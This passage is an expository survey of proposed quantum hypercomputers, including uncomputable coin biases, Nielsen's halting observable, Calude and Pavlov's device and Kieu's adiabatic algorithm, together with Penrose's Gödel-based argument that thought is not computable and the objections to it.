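A useful bias would therefore have to come from somewhere else, most obviously from a person who builds it. Fenner (2002), in *Status of Quantum Computing vis-a-vis Chomsky Hierarchy/Computing*, objects that a laboratory has to make every quantum gate by classical means, so nobody can calibrate one to a definite uncomputable amplitude such as Ω. Someone setting a dial to the first 20 digits of the halting number needs to have those digits already, and so already knows whether the first 20 programs halt and doesn't need the coin. The logician Martin Davis made the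 general point in *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation* (2006) that the uncomputable property has to be there before anyone can program a machine to use it.

Ord and Kieu themselves think it unlikely that anyone could prepare a chosen bias. An experimenter controls the bias through something like the time a particle spends in a magnetic field. The bias is a curved function of that setting, so errors that average out to zero in the setting do not average out in the bias. Suppose the amplitude of up is the cosine of an angle, and the experimenter aims for an angle of π/8, which gives a probability of 0.8536. If the angle averages exactly π/8 but has a typical random error of 0.01 radians, the mean probability falls by about 0.00007, enough to spoil the binary digits from about the fourteenth on. To correct for this, the experimenter would need to know the exact distribution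 of the errors.

Noise of this kind, if its distribution never changes, replaces one fixed number with another. The machine still reads a definite bias, but not the one the experimenter wanted. Drift is worse. To read the twentieth digit, the average bias has to stay constant to about one part in a million throughout the tosses, which take 8,900 years at a millisecond each and 3.3 days at a nanosecond each. If a magnet warms up in the meantime, a second run gives different digits, and the machine no longer answers even the question about its own coin. (The same applies to a noisy neuron as a source of biased tosses.)

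### Practical limits and laws of nature

One can reply that these are engineering difficulties. The Turing machine is also an idealisation, since no real computer has unlimited memory or runs forever without a fault. If we ignore those limits when we say what a computer can do in principle, it seems unfair to count a magnet's drift against the coin. Chow (2004), in *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, a mailing-list post about an essay by Davis, agrees with several of Davis's criticisms but has a similar worry, that even counting the marbles in a jar rests on physical assumptions about how well we can control the surroundings. Standard quantum mechanics also treats amplitudes as infinitely precise, as *The quantum measurement problem and physical reality* points out, so the coin breaks none of its laws.

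The reply is right that calibration limits do not prove uncomputable biases impossible, but its case for a useful one is weaker. An engineer can extend a computer's memory with more of the same parts, and can correct a faulty symbol because it should be one of a few known values. If a coin's bias drifts slightly, the new value is as valid as the old one, so restoring the old bias requires knowing its digits. Making the coin more accurate therefore takes more and more information that no program can supply.

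The remaining possibility is that nature provides the bias ready-made, so that some easily prepared qubit has an "up" probability of exactly Ω. No law of quantum mechanics forbids this. But the user would also need a reason to believe it, and tossing the coin could not provide one, because any finite number of tosses is compatible with a computable bias. Comparing the digits with running programs can expose some mistakes. If a digit of the halting coin indicates that program 7 never halts and program 7 then halts, the coin is wrong. If the digit indicates that program 7 halts, and it is still running after a thousand years, the digit may be right or wrong. The case for trusting the coin would have to rest on a well-tested theory from which the value Ω followed, and no such theory exists. (Proposed devices with infinitely many energy levels take a different route and build a problem into the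 laws governing the device, not into the digits of an amplitude.)

Ord and Kieu write that ruling out uncomputable mean values would "require an independent physical principle". It would have to be something like the principle that a program can calculate the probabilities of an experiment's outcomes to any accuracy whenever a finite description is enough to set up the experiment. This amounts to the bold physical Church-Turing thesis, applied to probabilities instead of individual outcomes. Requiring amplitudes to come in discrete steps would not be enough, because the average over many qubits could still be uncomputable if the proportions of the different amplitudes were uncomputable.

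Levin's Independence Postulate, if true, would exclude less. It would rule out a coin that anyone could find by following short instructions and whose bias encoded the halting problem, since the bias and the halting problem would share unlimited information. It would still permit a coin with an uncomputable bias whose digits looked like random tosses. No experiment has tested either principle directly, and it is hard to see how one could, since the margin of error of any measured probability contains both computable and uncomputable numbers.

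## Proposed quantum devices for solving the halting problem

A biased qubit stores its answers in the digits of a single amplitude, where even a tiny error can corrupt them. Other proposals use a system with infinitely many distinguishable states, such as light trapped between two mirrors, which can contain any whole number of photons. Each state stands for one program, one step of a program's run or one candidate solution. Proponents hope that a single quantum process can handle all of them in a finite time.

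### A measurement of the halting function

An observable is a quantity that an experiment might measure, such as energy. Mathematically, it assigns a number to each of a set of distinguishable states, and measuring it on one of those states always gives that state's number. The physicist Paul Dirac wrote in an influential textbook that an experimenter could in theory measure any observable.

*Computable functions, quantum measurements, and quantum dynamics* (Nielsen, 1997) describes a "halting observable" that would solve the halting problem if it could be measured. Number all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let h(n) be 1 if program n halts when given its own number as input, and 0 if it doesn't. The halting observable assigns the value h(n) to the state with n photons. To find out whether program 7 halts on input 7, an experimenter would prepare exactly seven photons and measure this observable.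 The result would always be correct.

The halting observable meets every mathematical requirement for an observable in standard quantum theory. So either a physical device could solve the halting problem, or some observables are impossible to measure even in principle.

A device that gave the right answer 90 per cent of the time for every photon number would still solve the halting problem, because the user could repeat the measurement. Any law that protected the Church-Turing thesis would therefore have to forbid even approximate measurements of the halting observable. Conservation laws, by contrast, prevent exact measurements of some observables but allow approximate ones.

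Nielsen constructed a similar example from the way a system evolves. Suppose programs 0, 2 and 3 halt and programs 1 and 4 do not. An evolution could turn 0, 2 and 3 photons into 1, 3 and 5 respectively, and 1 and 4 photons into 0 and 2. Extending this pattern to all programs gives a legitimate quantum evolution, because it sends different states to different states and reaches every state. The experimenter would prepare n photons, let them evolve and count them. An odd number would mean that program n halts.

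Nielsen did not offer a design for either device. Each must respond correctly to every photon number, and as with a biased qubit, an engineer who set the responses one by one would already have to know the answers. Testing every program of up to 200 bits would also take as many as 2²⁰⁰ photons. That many photons of visible light would carry more energy than the Sun emits in 40 million years.

Nature might still contain a process that happens to give these responses. Nielsen called this "far-fetched" but not inconsistent, and suggested that physicists could check such a process by running many programs for a long time, then postulate a new law if it never failed. He conjectured that the Church-Turing thesis is essentially correct, and thought physicists should look for the exact class of observables that experimenters can measure. Deutsch's proof that quantum computers compute only computable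 functions would rule out the halting observable if quantum computers could simulate every physical system, but Nielsen doubted that anyone had shown they can simulate systems with infinitely many states.

### False coins and Brownian paths

*Coins, Quantum Measurements, and Turing's Barrier* (Calude and Pavlov, 2002) starts from an old puzzle. A merchant has five stacks of one-gram coins, but the coins in one stack are each 0.001 grams too heavy. The merchant can find that stack with a single weighing of one coin from the first stack, two from the second, and so on up to five from the fifth. The total is 15 grams plus 0.001 grams for each heavy coin, so the excess identifies the stack.

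Now suppose there are infinitely many stacks, at most one of which is false. Deciding whether there is a false stack is equivalent to the halting problem. For a given program, let stack n be false if the program halts at step n. Then there is a false stack exactly when the program halts.

Calude and Pavlov's device starts with a randomly chosen list of numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, one for each stack, which together describe a superposition of all the stacks. Let δ be the fraction by which a false coin is too heavy. Each round of the process gives extra weight to the false stack, if there is one. If that is stack j, then after T rounds the measured quantity has grown from the sum of all the squares xₙ² to that sum plus

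((1 + δ)ᵀ − 1)xⱼ².

The device clicks if the growth exceeds a set margin. If it clicks, the program halts. If it doesn't, either the program never halts or xⱼ was too small for the growth to show.

The method works for a finite number of stacks with independent random numbers for the xₙ. With infinitely many stacks it fails, because any single xⱼ is negligible compared with the total, and the device misses the false stack with probability 1 however long it runs. Calude and Pavlov therefore took x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on to be the successive positions of a particle in Brownian motion, which tends to wander away from its starting point. They also changed the margin to ε times a weighted sum of the squares of the particle's steps, in which later steps count for less and less. They proved that the probability of a miss is then at most

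√( ε / (c((1 + δ)ᵀ − 1 − ε)) ),

where c is a constant that depends on the weights. In their example c is 1/e, or about 0.37.

This bound does not depend on j, so the user can calculate a sufficient T in advance. With δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, about 10,200 rounds reduce the probability of a miss to one in a thousand, whether the program would halt after ten steps or after 10¹⁰⁰. If the user initially considers halting and not halting equally likely and the device gives no signal, the probability that the program never halts is at least 99.9 per cent.

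The bound applies to Brownian paths, but no quantum state has the form of a Brownian path. The particle's typical distance from its starting point grows in proportion to √n, so the squares of its positions add up to infinity, whereas the squared amplitudes of a quantum state must add up to 1. The amplitudes therefore shrink towards zero along the list. For any fixed method of choosing states at random and any fixed number of rounds, a program that halts late enough will almost certainly produce no click. The device would have to run longer to detect later halting, as an ordinary computer would.

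The process has other unphysical features. It multiplies one amplitude by more than 1 in every round, so it does not preserve total probability, which the Schrödinger equation requires. Calude and Pavlov said that converting it into a process that does would be tedious but not difficult, and left this to another paper. The click is also triggered by an average over many measurements, while a single measurement gives only one of the possible values. Calude and Pavlov described the device as "more mathematical than physical" and made no engineering claims for it.

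### Kieu's algorithm

The physicist Tien Kieu, Ord's co-author on biased coins, announced the most detailed proposal in 2001. It concerns Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients and whole-number unknowns. David Hilbert's tenth problem, posed in 1900, was to find a general method for deciding whether such an equation has a solution. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no program can do this, and that any method that did would also solve the halting problem.

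The equation (x + 1)² − 2(y + 1)² = 0 has no solution in which x and y are whole numbers from 0 up, because √2 is not a ratio of whole numbers. A computer that only tried pairs of numbers could not show this, because its search would never end.

Kieu, in *Quantum Algorithm for Hilbert's Tenth Problem*, represents each unknown by the number of photons in a separate mode of light, meaning one way in which the light can vibrate. A Hamiltonian is the operator that specifies a system's energies and determines how it evolves. If D is the left-hand side of the equation, Kieu's final Hamiltonian is

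H_P = D(N₁, …, N_K)²,

where Nᵢ is the number of photons in mode i. In the example, the state with x photons in one mode and y in the other has energy ((x + 1)² − 2(y + 1)²)². The lowest possible energy is zero if the equation has a solution and at least 1 if it has none. Kieu thus turned a question about infinitely many numbers into a question about the ground state, the state of lowest energy.

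An experimenter can't easily put a system straight into an unknown ground state. Kieu begins with a different Hamiltonian,

H_I = Σ (aᵢ† − αᵢ*)(aᵢ − αᵢ),

where aᵢ removes a photon from mode i, aᵢ† adds one, and αᵢ is a number that the experimenter chooses. Its ground state is a coherent state, the kind of light that an ideal laser produces. The experimenter then changes the Hamiltonian gradually over a time T, according to

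H(t) = (1 − t/T)H_I + (t/T)H_P.

By the adiabatic theorem of quantum mechanics, a system that starts in its ground state will very probably remain in the ground state if its Hamiltonian changes slowly enough. The time required grows roughly as 1/g², where g is the smallest gap between the two lowest energies during the process.

At the end, the experimenter counts the photons in each mode and substitutes the numbers into the equation. If the numbers solve it, the answer is certainly yes. If they don't, either the equation has no solution or the system was not in its ground state. The method works only if the experimenter can tell these two cases apart.

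### How to recognise the ground state

*The quantum algorithm of Kieu does not solve the Hilbert's tenth problem* (Tsirelson, 2001) showed that no fixed evolution time T would work for every problem. Tsirelson considered a function that is 1 everywhere except at a single unknown number n, where it is 0. The system's final states with and without that zero differ by at most T times the amplitude for finding n photons in the starting state. That amplitude approaches zero as n increases, so for large enough n the system ends almost where it would have ended if the function were 1 everywhere.

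If α = 1 and the unit of time is a nanosecond, the process has to last at least two seconds to have a better than even chance of finding a dip at 20 photons, and more than 10⁶² years for a dip at 100 photons. A larger α would move the starting state towards larger photon numbers, but the dip could always be at a larger number still.

The required time T is finite for each equation, so Kieu proposed repeating the process with larger and larger T until a test shows that the system has reached its ground state. In an early version of the test, the experimenter compares the measured frequencies with a computer simulation that includes only finitely many photon numbers. Kieu later proposed a simpler rule, that a final state occurring with probability above one half is the ground state. Kieu's *Quantum adiabatic algorithm for Hilbert's tenth problem* proves this for systems with two states and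 argues that it extends to systems with infinitely many.

Warren Smith's *Three counterexamples refuting Kieu's plan for "quantum adiabatic hypercomputation"* (2005) showed that the rule is false. It gives a four-state system in which a state other than the ground state ends with a probability of 91 per cent, and another four-state system in which that probability is above 99.999 per cent.

Kieu objected that these systems lacked the special structure of H_I and H_P. Smith then took Kieu's Hamiltonians with α = 1 and kept only the states with 0 to 4 photons, which had final energies of 2, 4, 5, 3 and 1. After a run with T = 13.3444, the state with energy 2 had a probability of 99.9 per cent, and the ground state, with energy 1, had about 0.02 per cent. About three-quarters of the way through the run, the two lowest energies came extremely close without crossing, and almost all the probability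 passed from the lower state to the upper one. Lowering every energy by 1 would leave the probabilities unchanged, but the rule would then report that an equation with a solution had none.

In *On the identification of the ground state based on occupation probabilities*, Kieu confirmed Smith's figures and attributed them to leaving out all states with more than four photons. With the same T, the rule gave the right state when α was greater than 2 and when the five states were joined in a ring. Kieu added a condition to the rule and reported a proof that the condition always holds when there are infinitely many states.

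No such repair can succeed. Smith showed that if computers can simulate these systems for any finite time, then no program can calculate a sufficient T for every equation. Similar reasoning applies to any test that uses only the final probabilities. If such a test always worked, a computer could simulate the process for T = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, apply the test to the simulated probabilities and solve the halting problem without any quantum device. Since no computer can solve the halting problem, the test must sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer.

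Kieu replied to this kind of argument that a simulation can include only finitely many photon numbers and that nobody knows how many are enough. For a given T, however, we can calculate how many are enough. H_P depends only on the photon numbers and cannot change them. Only H_I can, and it is the same for every equation with the same number of unknowns. With one mode, and with time measured in the natural units of H_I, the average number of photons at the end is at most |α|²(1 + T/2)². For α = 1 and T = 13.3444, this bound is less than 59 for every equation. States with vastly more photons have negligible probability, so a simulation can ignore them. A computer can therefore simulate each run as accurately as the test requires, and a proof that the rule always works for infinitely many states cannot be correct.

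Hagar and Korolev (2007), in *Quantum Hypercomputation*, compare the time Kieu's method requires with the longest running time of any halting program of a given size. Both times are finite, but no program can calculate either in general. Hagar and Korolev conclude that an experimenter who measures a non-zero energy without knowing the required time cannot tell whether it is the lowest energy or that of an excited state.

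(Smith also found a smaller error, which can be corrected. Many equations have infinitely many solutions or equally good near-solutions, so there is no single ground state. In the example above, x + 1 and y + 1 can be 1 and 1, 3 and 2, 7 and 5, or 17 and 12, all with energy 1. Smith constructed equations with a unique minimum that are still undecidable, by allowing unknowns in the exponents.)

### Precision

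Kieu's device also needs exact coefficients. Suppose an apparatus for the equation (x + 1)² − 2(y + 1)² = 0 has a coefficient of 1.99996164 instead of 2, an error of about 0.002 per cent. Because 1.99996164 is the square of 1.4142, the altered Hamiltonian has a zero-energy state at x + 1 = 7,071 and y + 1 = 5,000. Substituting these numbers into the original equation would expose the mistake, but the experimenter would not have found the true lowest energy. For other equations, an error could raise the energy of a genuine solution and hide it. Smith proved that no approach like Kieu's can solve Diophantine equations in general unless the Hamiltonian is infinitely precise.

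Hodges's main objection in *Can quantum computing solve classically unsolvable problems?* is that Kieu's device is too sensitive to small errors, a problem he says would remain even if someone repaired the mathematics. Physicists normally trust a model because small errors in it cause small errors in its predictions. For instance, a simple equation describes the hydrogen atom well although it leaves out relativity. In Kieu's device, however, arbitrarily large photon numbers matter, and a small error in a coefficient has an arbitrarily large effect on the energies of the corresponding states.

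Kieu (2006) answers in *Reply to Andrew Hodges* that the device needs only unbounded, not infinite, precision. Each equation requires only a finite search, so a finite number of correct digits is enough, and no known physical law limits how many digits an experimenter can obtain. This is correct, but the number of digits needed depends on how far the search must go. Checking the example up to x = y = 1,000,000 requires a coefficient accurate to better than one part in a trillion. Nobody can calculate in advance how far the search must go for every equation, so the experimenter doesn't know when the apparatus is precise enough.

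The reply gives an example of a physical system that already behaves like the device. When experimenters slowly strengthen a lattice of light that holds a cloud of extremely cold atoms, the atoms can settle into a state with the same whole number m of atoms at each site. Kieu interprets this as solving the equation x − m = 0. The experiment shows that a quantum system can settle on an exact whole number without exact controls, but that equation is trivial, and the undecidable ones need interactions that single out arbitrarily large numbers. Kieu also suggests averaging the results of many imprecise devices, but concedes that the average coefficients would still have to be exact and that the spread of the results might be infinite, in which case averaging would not help. The paper leaves open whether anyone could build the device.

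### Physical limits on energy, memory and time

An additional physical principle might rule out all these devices. *Computable Functions, the Church-Turing Thesis and the Quantum Measurement Problem* (Srikanth, 2004) proposes that each amplitude has a finite precision of μ bits. A system collapses when entanglement with its surroundings takes it past about 2^μ states. Srikanth estimates μ at roughly 10²³ if the largest object that can remain in superposition has about as many qubits as there are atoms in a few grams of matter. In this theory, collapse restricts what a quantum system can compute. The evidence is weak because the paper infers the limit from the measurement problem, for which physicists have several other explanations.

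A better-supported limit comes from gravity. In *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, Borsten and Kim (2026) examine a different route to hypercomputation, in which a computer travels through curved spacetime and runs for an infinite time while its user waits for a finite one. The computer sends a signal if it finds that a program halts, so if no signal has arrived by a certain moment, the user knows that the program never halts. General relativity alone allows some spacetimes where this is possible. In flat spacetime, a user can also gain computing time by accelerating, since less time passes for the user than for a computer left behind.

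Quantum effects limit the gain. An accelerating user is heated by Unruh radiation, which gets hotter as the acceleration increases. Borsten and Kim show that a user who can survive temperatures up to Θ can gain a factor of at most e^(πΘτ) during a wait of length τ, in units where the basic constants equal 1. They derive similar limits for several curved spacetimes. At room temperature, the limit allows a factor of about e^(10¹⁴) in one second, but solving the halting problem requires an infinite gain.

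Borsten and Kim pair this with the Bekenstein bound, which limits how many distinguishable states a system of a given size and energy can have. They do not discuss the devices proposed by Nielsen, by Calude and Pavlov, or by Kieu, but the bound is relevant to all three because each uses infinitely many states. Under the bound, a device ten centimetres across with a mass of one kilogram could store at most about 10⁴² bits. If the bound is correct, a device of fixed size and energy can represent only finitely many programs, steps or candidate solutions, and a program could store all the device's answers in a table.

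Interest in such machines continues, but nobody has built one. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025), a comment on claims that undecidability makes the universe impossible to simulate, notes that nobody has shown that any proposed hypercomputer can be built. It attributes this to the Church-Turing thesis, but this explanation is weak because a working hypercomputer would refute the thesis's physical form.

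### The role of randomness

None of these devices would get its power from randomness. Nielsen's measurement gives the right answer with certainty. Calude and Pavlov use random numbers to choose the starting state, which leaves a small chance of error. In Kieu's algorithm, collapse is an obstacle because it prevents the experimenter from reading the amplitudes directly, so the experimenter must repeat the procedure many times.

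According to Hodges, Kieu had presented randomness as the reason the algorithm could surpass a Turing machine. Hodges replied with the theorem of De Leeuw and colleagues that random outcomes can yield something uncomputable only if their probabilities are uncomputable. In Kieu's device, the amplitudes that determine those probabilities develop deterministically from the starting state, so any extra power would have to come from the infinitely precise Hamiltonian. In reply, Kieu accepted that being probabilistic is not enough to make the algorithm a hypercomputer.

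## Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem that thought is not computable

Penrose starts from what mathematicians can do, whereas people who design devices to solve the halting problem start from physics. He argues that if mathematicians can do something no Turing machine can, their brains must use an uncomputable process, whether or not physicists have found one. His case that they can rests on Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931.

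### Gödel's theorems

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference that are precise enough for a program to check any proof. A program can list all the system's theorems by generating every possible proof in turn. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true.

Penrose's argument mainly concerns statements of the form "program p never halts on input x", which he calls P-sentences. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is equivalent to a P-sentence, because it is true exactly when a program that searches for a counterexample runs forever.

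Let F be a formal system that includes Peano arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a P-sentence G(F) that is true exactly if F does not prove it. If F proved G(F), the proof would be finite, so F could verify it and would also prove that G(F) has a proof. That amounts to the negation of G(F), so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore does not prove G(F), so G(F) is true. This is the core of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. By the second theorem, a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency.

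*Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose's second book on the subject, puts the result in terms of programs. Suppose a program A takes a program number q and an input n, and halts only if program q never halts on n. A may also run forever in many cases where program q does. Now consider the program that takes a number n and runs A on the pair (n, n). This program has some number k in the list of all programs, so program k halts on input k exactly if A halts on (k, k). But if A halted on (k, k), program k would have to run forever on k, which is a contradiction. So A never halts on (k, k), and program k never halts on k. Anyone who knows that A halts only when it should can work this out, although A never gives the answer.

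### The versions of Lucas and Penrose

The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the theorem against the view that the mind is a machine:

1. A machine has finitely many types of operation and finitely many built-in assumptions, so the arithmetical statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, the machine cannot produce the system's Gödel sentence as true.
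3. A human mind can see that the sentence is true.
4. Therefore no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Lucas compared the argument to a game in which a mechanist specifies a machine and Lucas points to its Gödel sentence. If the mechanist adds that sentence to the machine's axioms, or even adds a rule that keeps adding such sentences forever, the result is a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. Turing had objected that a person can triumph over only one machine at a time. Lucas replied that one is enough, because the mechanist has to claim that the mind is equivalent to some particular machine.

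Step 3 is the weak point, because seeing that the Gödel sentence is true requires knowing that the machine's system is consistent. Penrose acknowledged this problem in the 1990 summary of *The Emperor's New Mind*. Mathematicians who used an algorithm would have no way of knowing what it was, let alone that it was valid. The 1989 book therefore adds further steps:

1. Suppose that mathematicians judge truth by following algorithms.
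2. An argument that convinces one mathematician will convince any other who fully grasps it, so their algorithms must all be equivalent to one shared formal system.
3. Mathematicians cannot know that this system is the one they use. If they did, they would accept its Gödel sentence, which the system does not prove.
4. So mathematicians rely on rules whose validity they can never know.
5. But mathematicians accept a proof only when they can break it down into simple, obvious steps. Relying on obscure rules contradicts the whole practice.
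6. Therefore mathematicians do not judge truth by an algorithm.

Penrose thought this as clear a refutation as anyone could hope for "short of an actual mathematical proof". The argument in *Shadows of the Mind* is meant to be tighter. Penrose (1996) restated it in *Beyond the Doubting of a Shadow*, a reply to nine critics:

1. Suppose that F captures every method of proof that humans could in principle use, or "I am F" for short.
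2. Human methods of proof are sound, so F is sound. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". The axiom is true by supposition, so F′ is sound too.
3. The Gödel sentence G(F′) is therefore true, and F′ does not prove it.
4. But I have just worked out that if I am F, then G(F′) is true. F contains all my methods of reasoning, so F′ should be able to reach the same conclusion.
5. This contradicts step 3, so I am not F.

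The soundness of F follows from the supposition that we are F, so nobody has to inspect F to see that it is sound. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) rejected the earlier versions of the argument but found this one challenging, and complained that Penrose had buried it at the end of a long chapter.

### Machines with random elements

Lucas and Penrose both considered machines that make random choices. Lucas imagined one that chose by counting how many radium atoms in a container had decayed in the past half-minute. It could choose only between steps that would not lead to inconsistency, such as which theorem to prove next. Lucas then applied Gödel's theorem to everything the machine might prove, whatever choices it made. This is legitimate because a program can follow every branch and list the results.

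Restricting the machine to consistent steps is not enough, however. A machine that starts from a sound system F could toss a coin to decide whether to add G(F) or its negation as an axiom. Each branch is consistent, but the combined list of their theorems contains a contradiction. The argument fails unless every branch produces only truths. Lucas admitted that we cannot outsmart a machine to the extent that it acts at random, but he dismissed such a machine's performance as an unconvincing imitation of intelligence.

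*Shadows of the Mind* considers imaginary robots that learn mathematics by a process that may include random inputs. Penrose's argument against them assumes that "random elements play no fundamentally important role in their behaviour". He presents the possibility that they do as absurd in a dialogue near the end of the book's first part, where a robot goes mad after concluding that God must have planted its mathematical ability through the chance elements in its construction.

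The theorems on random bits mostly support Penrose's assumption that randomness would not help explain mathematical insight. Suppose the P-sentences that humans could in principle establish form one fixed set. If a machine with fair coins had a nonzero chance of listing exactly that set, an ordinary program could list it too, by the theorem of De Leeuw and colleagues. So if Penrose is right that no program can list the set, no program with coins can either. Collapse that only follows the Born rule, with computable probabilities, would then not help explain the insight.

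The theorems do not cover lists that change from run to run. The machine that tosses coins to print a string of each length can also assert of every string that no program more than ten bits shorter prints it. Each assertion is equivalent to a P-sentence, and all of them are very probably true, but a consistent formal system proves only finitely many of them. A machine without any insight can thus produce infinitely many truths that a given formal system cannot prove. It cannot give a reason for any of them, and a second run would produce different ones. An argument that human thought is uncomputable must therefore show that mathematicians agree on the same truths, as well as that no single system proves them all, which is why Penrose's premise about communicable proofs matters.

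An algorithm for doing mathematics is finite, so random choices during learning could also produce one that is sound, even if nobody can see that it is. Blind choices would be extremely unlikely to do this, but learning procedures keep the changes that work and discard the rest, which makes the result less miraculous than the robot's explanation suggests.

### Seeing that the Gödel sentence is true

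In 1960, Hilary Putnam made the basic objection to step 3 of Lucas's argument, against an earlier version by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. A person can prove only that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can prove this too. To conclude that G(F) is true, the person has to know that F is consistent, and Chalmers sees no reason to expect this if F is as complicated as a human brain.

In *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, the logician Solomon Feferman reviewed the mathematics of *Shadows of the Mind* and found several errors. One is Penrose's claim that adding the Gödel sentence G(F) to a consistent system F always gives another consistent system. A counterexample starts with Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". This system is consistent, because otherwise Peano arithmetic would prove its own consistency, which it cannot do. But adding the statement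 that this system is consistent produces an inconsistent one. If the system is consistent, then so is Peano arithmetic, which is part of it, so the enlarged system proves that Peano arithmetic is both consistent and inconsistent. Mathematicians who started from a consistent system with a false axiom and accepted every Gödel sentence they came to could therefore end up with a contradiction.

Penrose accepted the corrections and changed later printings of the book. Feferman did not think the errors alone defeated the argument. He also found it extremely implausible that the mind works like a computer, but said that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen his view. Mathematicians plainly do not find proofs by searching through all possible ones, but the Gödel argument has to show that no program could arrive at the same results by any method.

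In practice, mathematicians' judgments about whether a system is consistent are rather uncertain. In *Can computers become conscious?*, a 2016 symposium talk replying to Penrose, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was willing to bet a leg on the consistency of Peano arithmetic. He thought the standard axioms of set theory seemed consistent too, but had no idea whether they would remain so with one of the strongest proposed axioms added. He reached these judgments by fallible trial and error, and Gödel's theorem does not prevent a program from doing the same.

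### Knowing which program one is

Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that Lucas's reasoning supports at most the conclusion that if I am a Turing machine, I cannot know which one I am. Gödel had reached a similar position in a 1951 lecture. Peter Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018) reconstructs Gödel's position with three sets of statements. F contains what a given formal system proves, K contains what an idealised human mind can prove, and T contains the truths.

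If the mind can prove that everything in F is true, it can also prove that F is consistent, which F itself cannot prove, so K is larger than F. But there may be a system F* that proves exactly what the mind can, as long as the mind cannot prove that F* is correct. In that case K equals F*, and some truth that F* misses is one the mind can neither prove nor refute. Gödel concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that no human mind could solve. He believed the first but did not think he could prove it.

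To test whether a better argument might exist, Koellner uses EAT, an axiom system that combines Peano arithmetic with rules for truth and generous assumptions about an ideal mind. This mind knows every truth of elementary logic, including those too long to write with all the particles in the observable universe. It draws every consequence of what it knows, knows only truths, and knows that it knows them. Gödel's either-or conclusion is provable in EAT, but results by the logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson show that EAT contains no proof that the mind surpasses every machine. A successful argument would therefore need some assumption beyond those in EAT, which Koellner thinks already include everything Lucas and the early Penrose relied on. These results do not show that the mind is a machine.

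Penrose grants that a hidden algorithm is logically possible but finds it far-fetched. In *Shadows of the Mind* he argues that we could see that F was sound by checking that its axioms were true and its rules valid, since mathematicians would not rely on rules they found fundamentally dubious. Chalmers replies that F might be a simulation of an entire brain that contains nothing resembling an axiom or a rule. Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as hard to understand as the brain. Mathematicians can check every line of a proof without knowing how their brains work.

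Chalmers points out that if neuroscientists worked out the brain's program and told us, we would have used our senses to get information from outside the program. A program could likewise learn its own description from outside and conclude that its Gödel sentence was true. This would not contradict Gödel's theorem, which limits only what the program can prove from its own resources.

One of Penrose's two replies is that we need not know the finished program, only the procedure that produced it. The people who built learning robots would know the general methods for building them, and a clever enough robot could understand those methods too. However, what a robot ends up believing also depends on its data and on any random choices during learning. A robot that followed every possible course of learning would get a list of what all possible robots assert, but that list is sound only if none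 of them ever makes a mistake.

Penrose's other reply is that a hidden algorithm for mathematics would have to handle questions that the standard axioms of set theory cannot settle, and such questions made no difference to our ancestors' survival. Natural selection, he argues, must instead have favoured a general capacity for understanding. Aaronson reports that Penrose proposed at the 2016 symposium to drop the Gödel argument and rely on this one. Aaronson answered that claims that something could not have evolved have a poor record in biology, and joked that the rarity of people obsessed with proving theorems is just what one would expect of an ability with no survival value. A more basic difficulty is that a general capacity for understanding could be computable, and Penrose needs the Gödel argument to show that it is not.

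### Mistakes

Gödel's theorem restricts only consistent systems, and people contradict themselves. Putnam suggested to Lucas that humans might be inconsistent machines. Lucas replied that an inconsistent formal system proves every statement, whereas people withdraw a claim when they notice a contradiction. He called human beings "not so much inconsistent as fallible". Penrose similarly regards mathematical mistakes as correctable in principle. He asks how mathematicians could recognise and approach a standard of correctness that is beyond computation if they were computational.

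A simple program does something very similar. When asked whether program p runs forever, it answers "yes" and starts running p. If p ever halts, it changes the answer to "no". It changes its answer at most once and ends up with the right one for every program, so it is eventually right about every P-sentence. This is not hypercomputation, because the user never knows whether the current answer is final. But it shows that a computable process can approach an uncomputable standard by correcting its mistakes. Mathematicians are often in the same position as the user. Penrose mentions two who wrongly believed they were right: the logician Gottlob Frege, whose theory of sets turned out to be inconsistent, and Alfred Kempe, who published a mistaken proof of the four-colour theorem.

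Lucas had considered a suggestion by the logician Hartley Rogers that a machine might adopt unproved statements provisionally and drop them if they led to contradictions. He thought Gödel's method would work against this machine as well, because the machine still followed definite rules. But Gödel's method applies to systems whose theorems a program can list. If a machine can withdraw its statements, there may be no program that lists the ones it finally keeps.

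Penrose also argues that mistakes could save the computational view only if a "conspiracy" prevented any program from removing them, even from the finite set of robot assertions that his argument needs to be free of mistakes. No conspiracy seems necessary. For any finite set of assertions, there is a program that removes the false ones, because it can contain a list of them. But the robots would have to know that they had the right list, and for that they would have to settle the P-sentences in question.

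### Being certain of one's own soundness

Objections about unknown programs do not apply to the 1994 argument, which does not require anyone to identify F. Chalmers, using an argument suggested by Daryl McCullough, instead attacks the premise that we know our own methods are sound. Suppose I am certain that I never hold contradictory beliefs. Suppose also that I can do arithmetic, know what I believe, and accept the simple logical consequences of my beliefs. As in Gödel's proof, there is a sentence G equivalent to "I do not believe G".

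1. If I believed G, I would also believe that I believed it. But G is equivalent to my not believing it, so I would believe that too. My beliefs would be contradictory.
2. I am certain that my beliefs are not contradictory, so I conclude that I do not believe G.
3. This conclusion is equivalent to G, so I now believe G.
4. By step 1, my beliefs are contradictory.

Chalmers concludes that Penrose blamed the wrong premise. The contradiction in Penrose's 1994 argument comes from our supposed certainty that we are sound, and it can be derived without assuming that I am a program F. We may well be sound, but we cannot be certain of it in this way.

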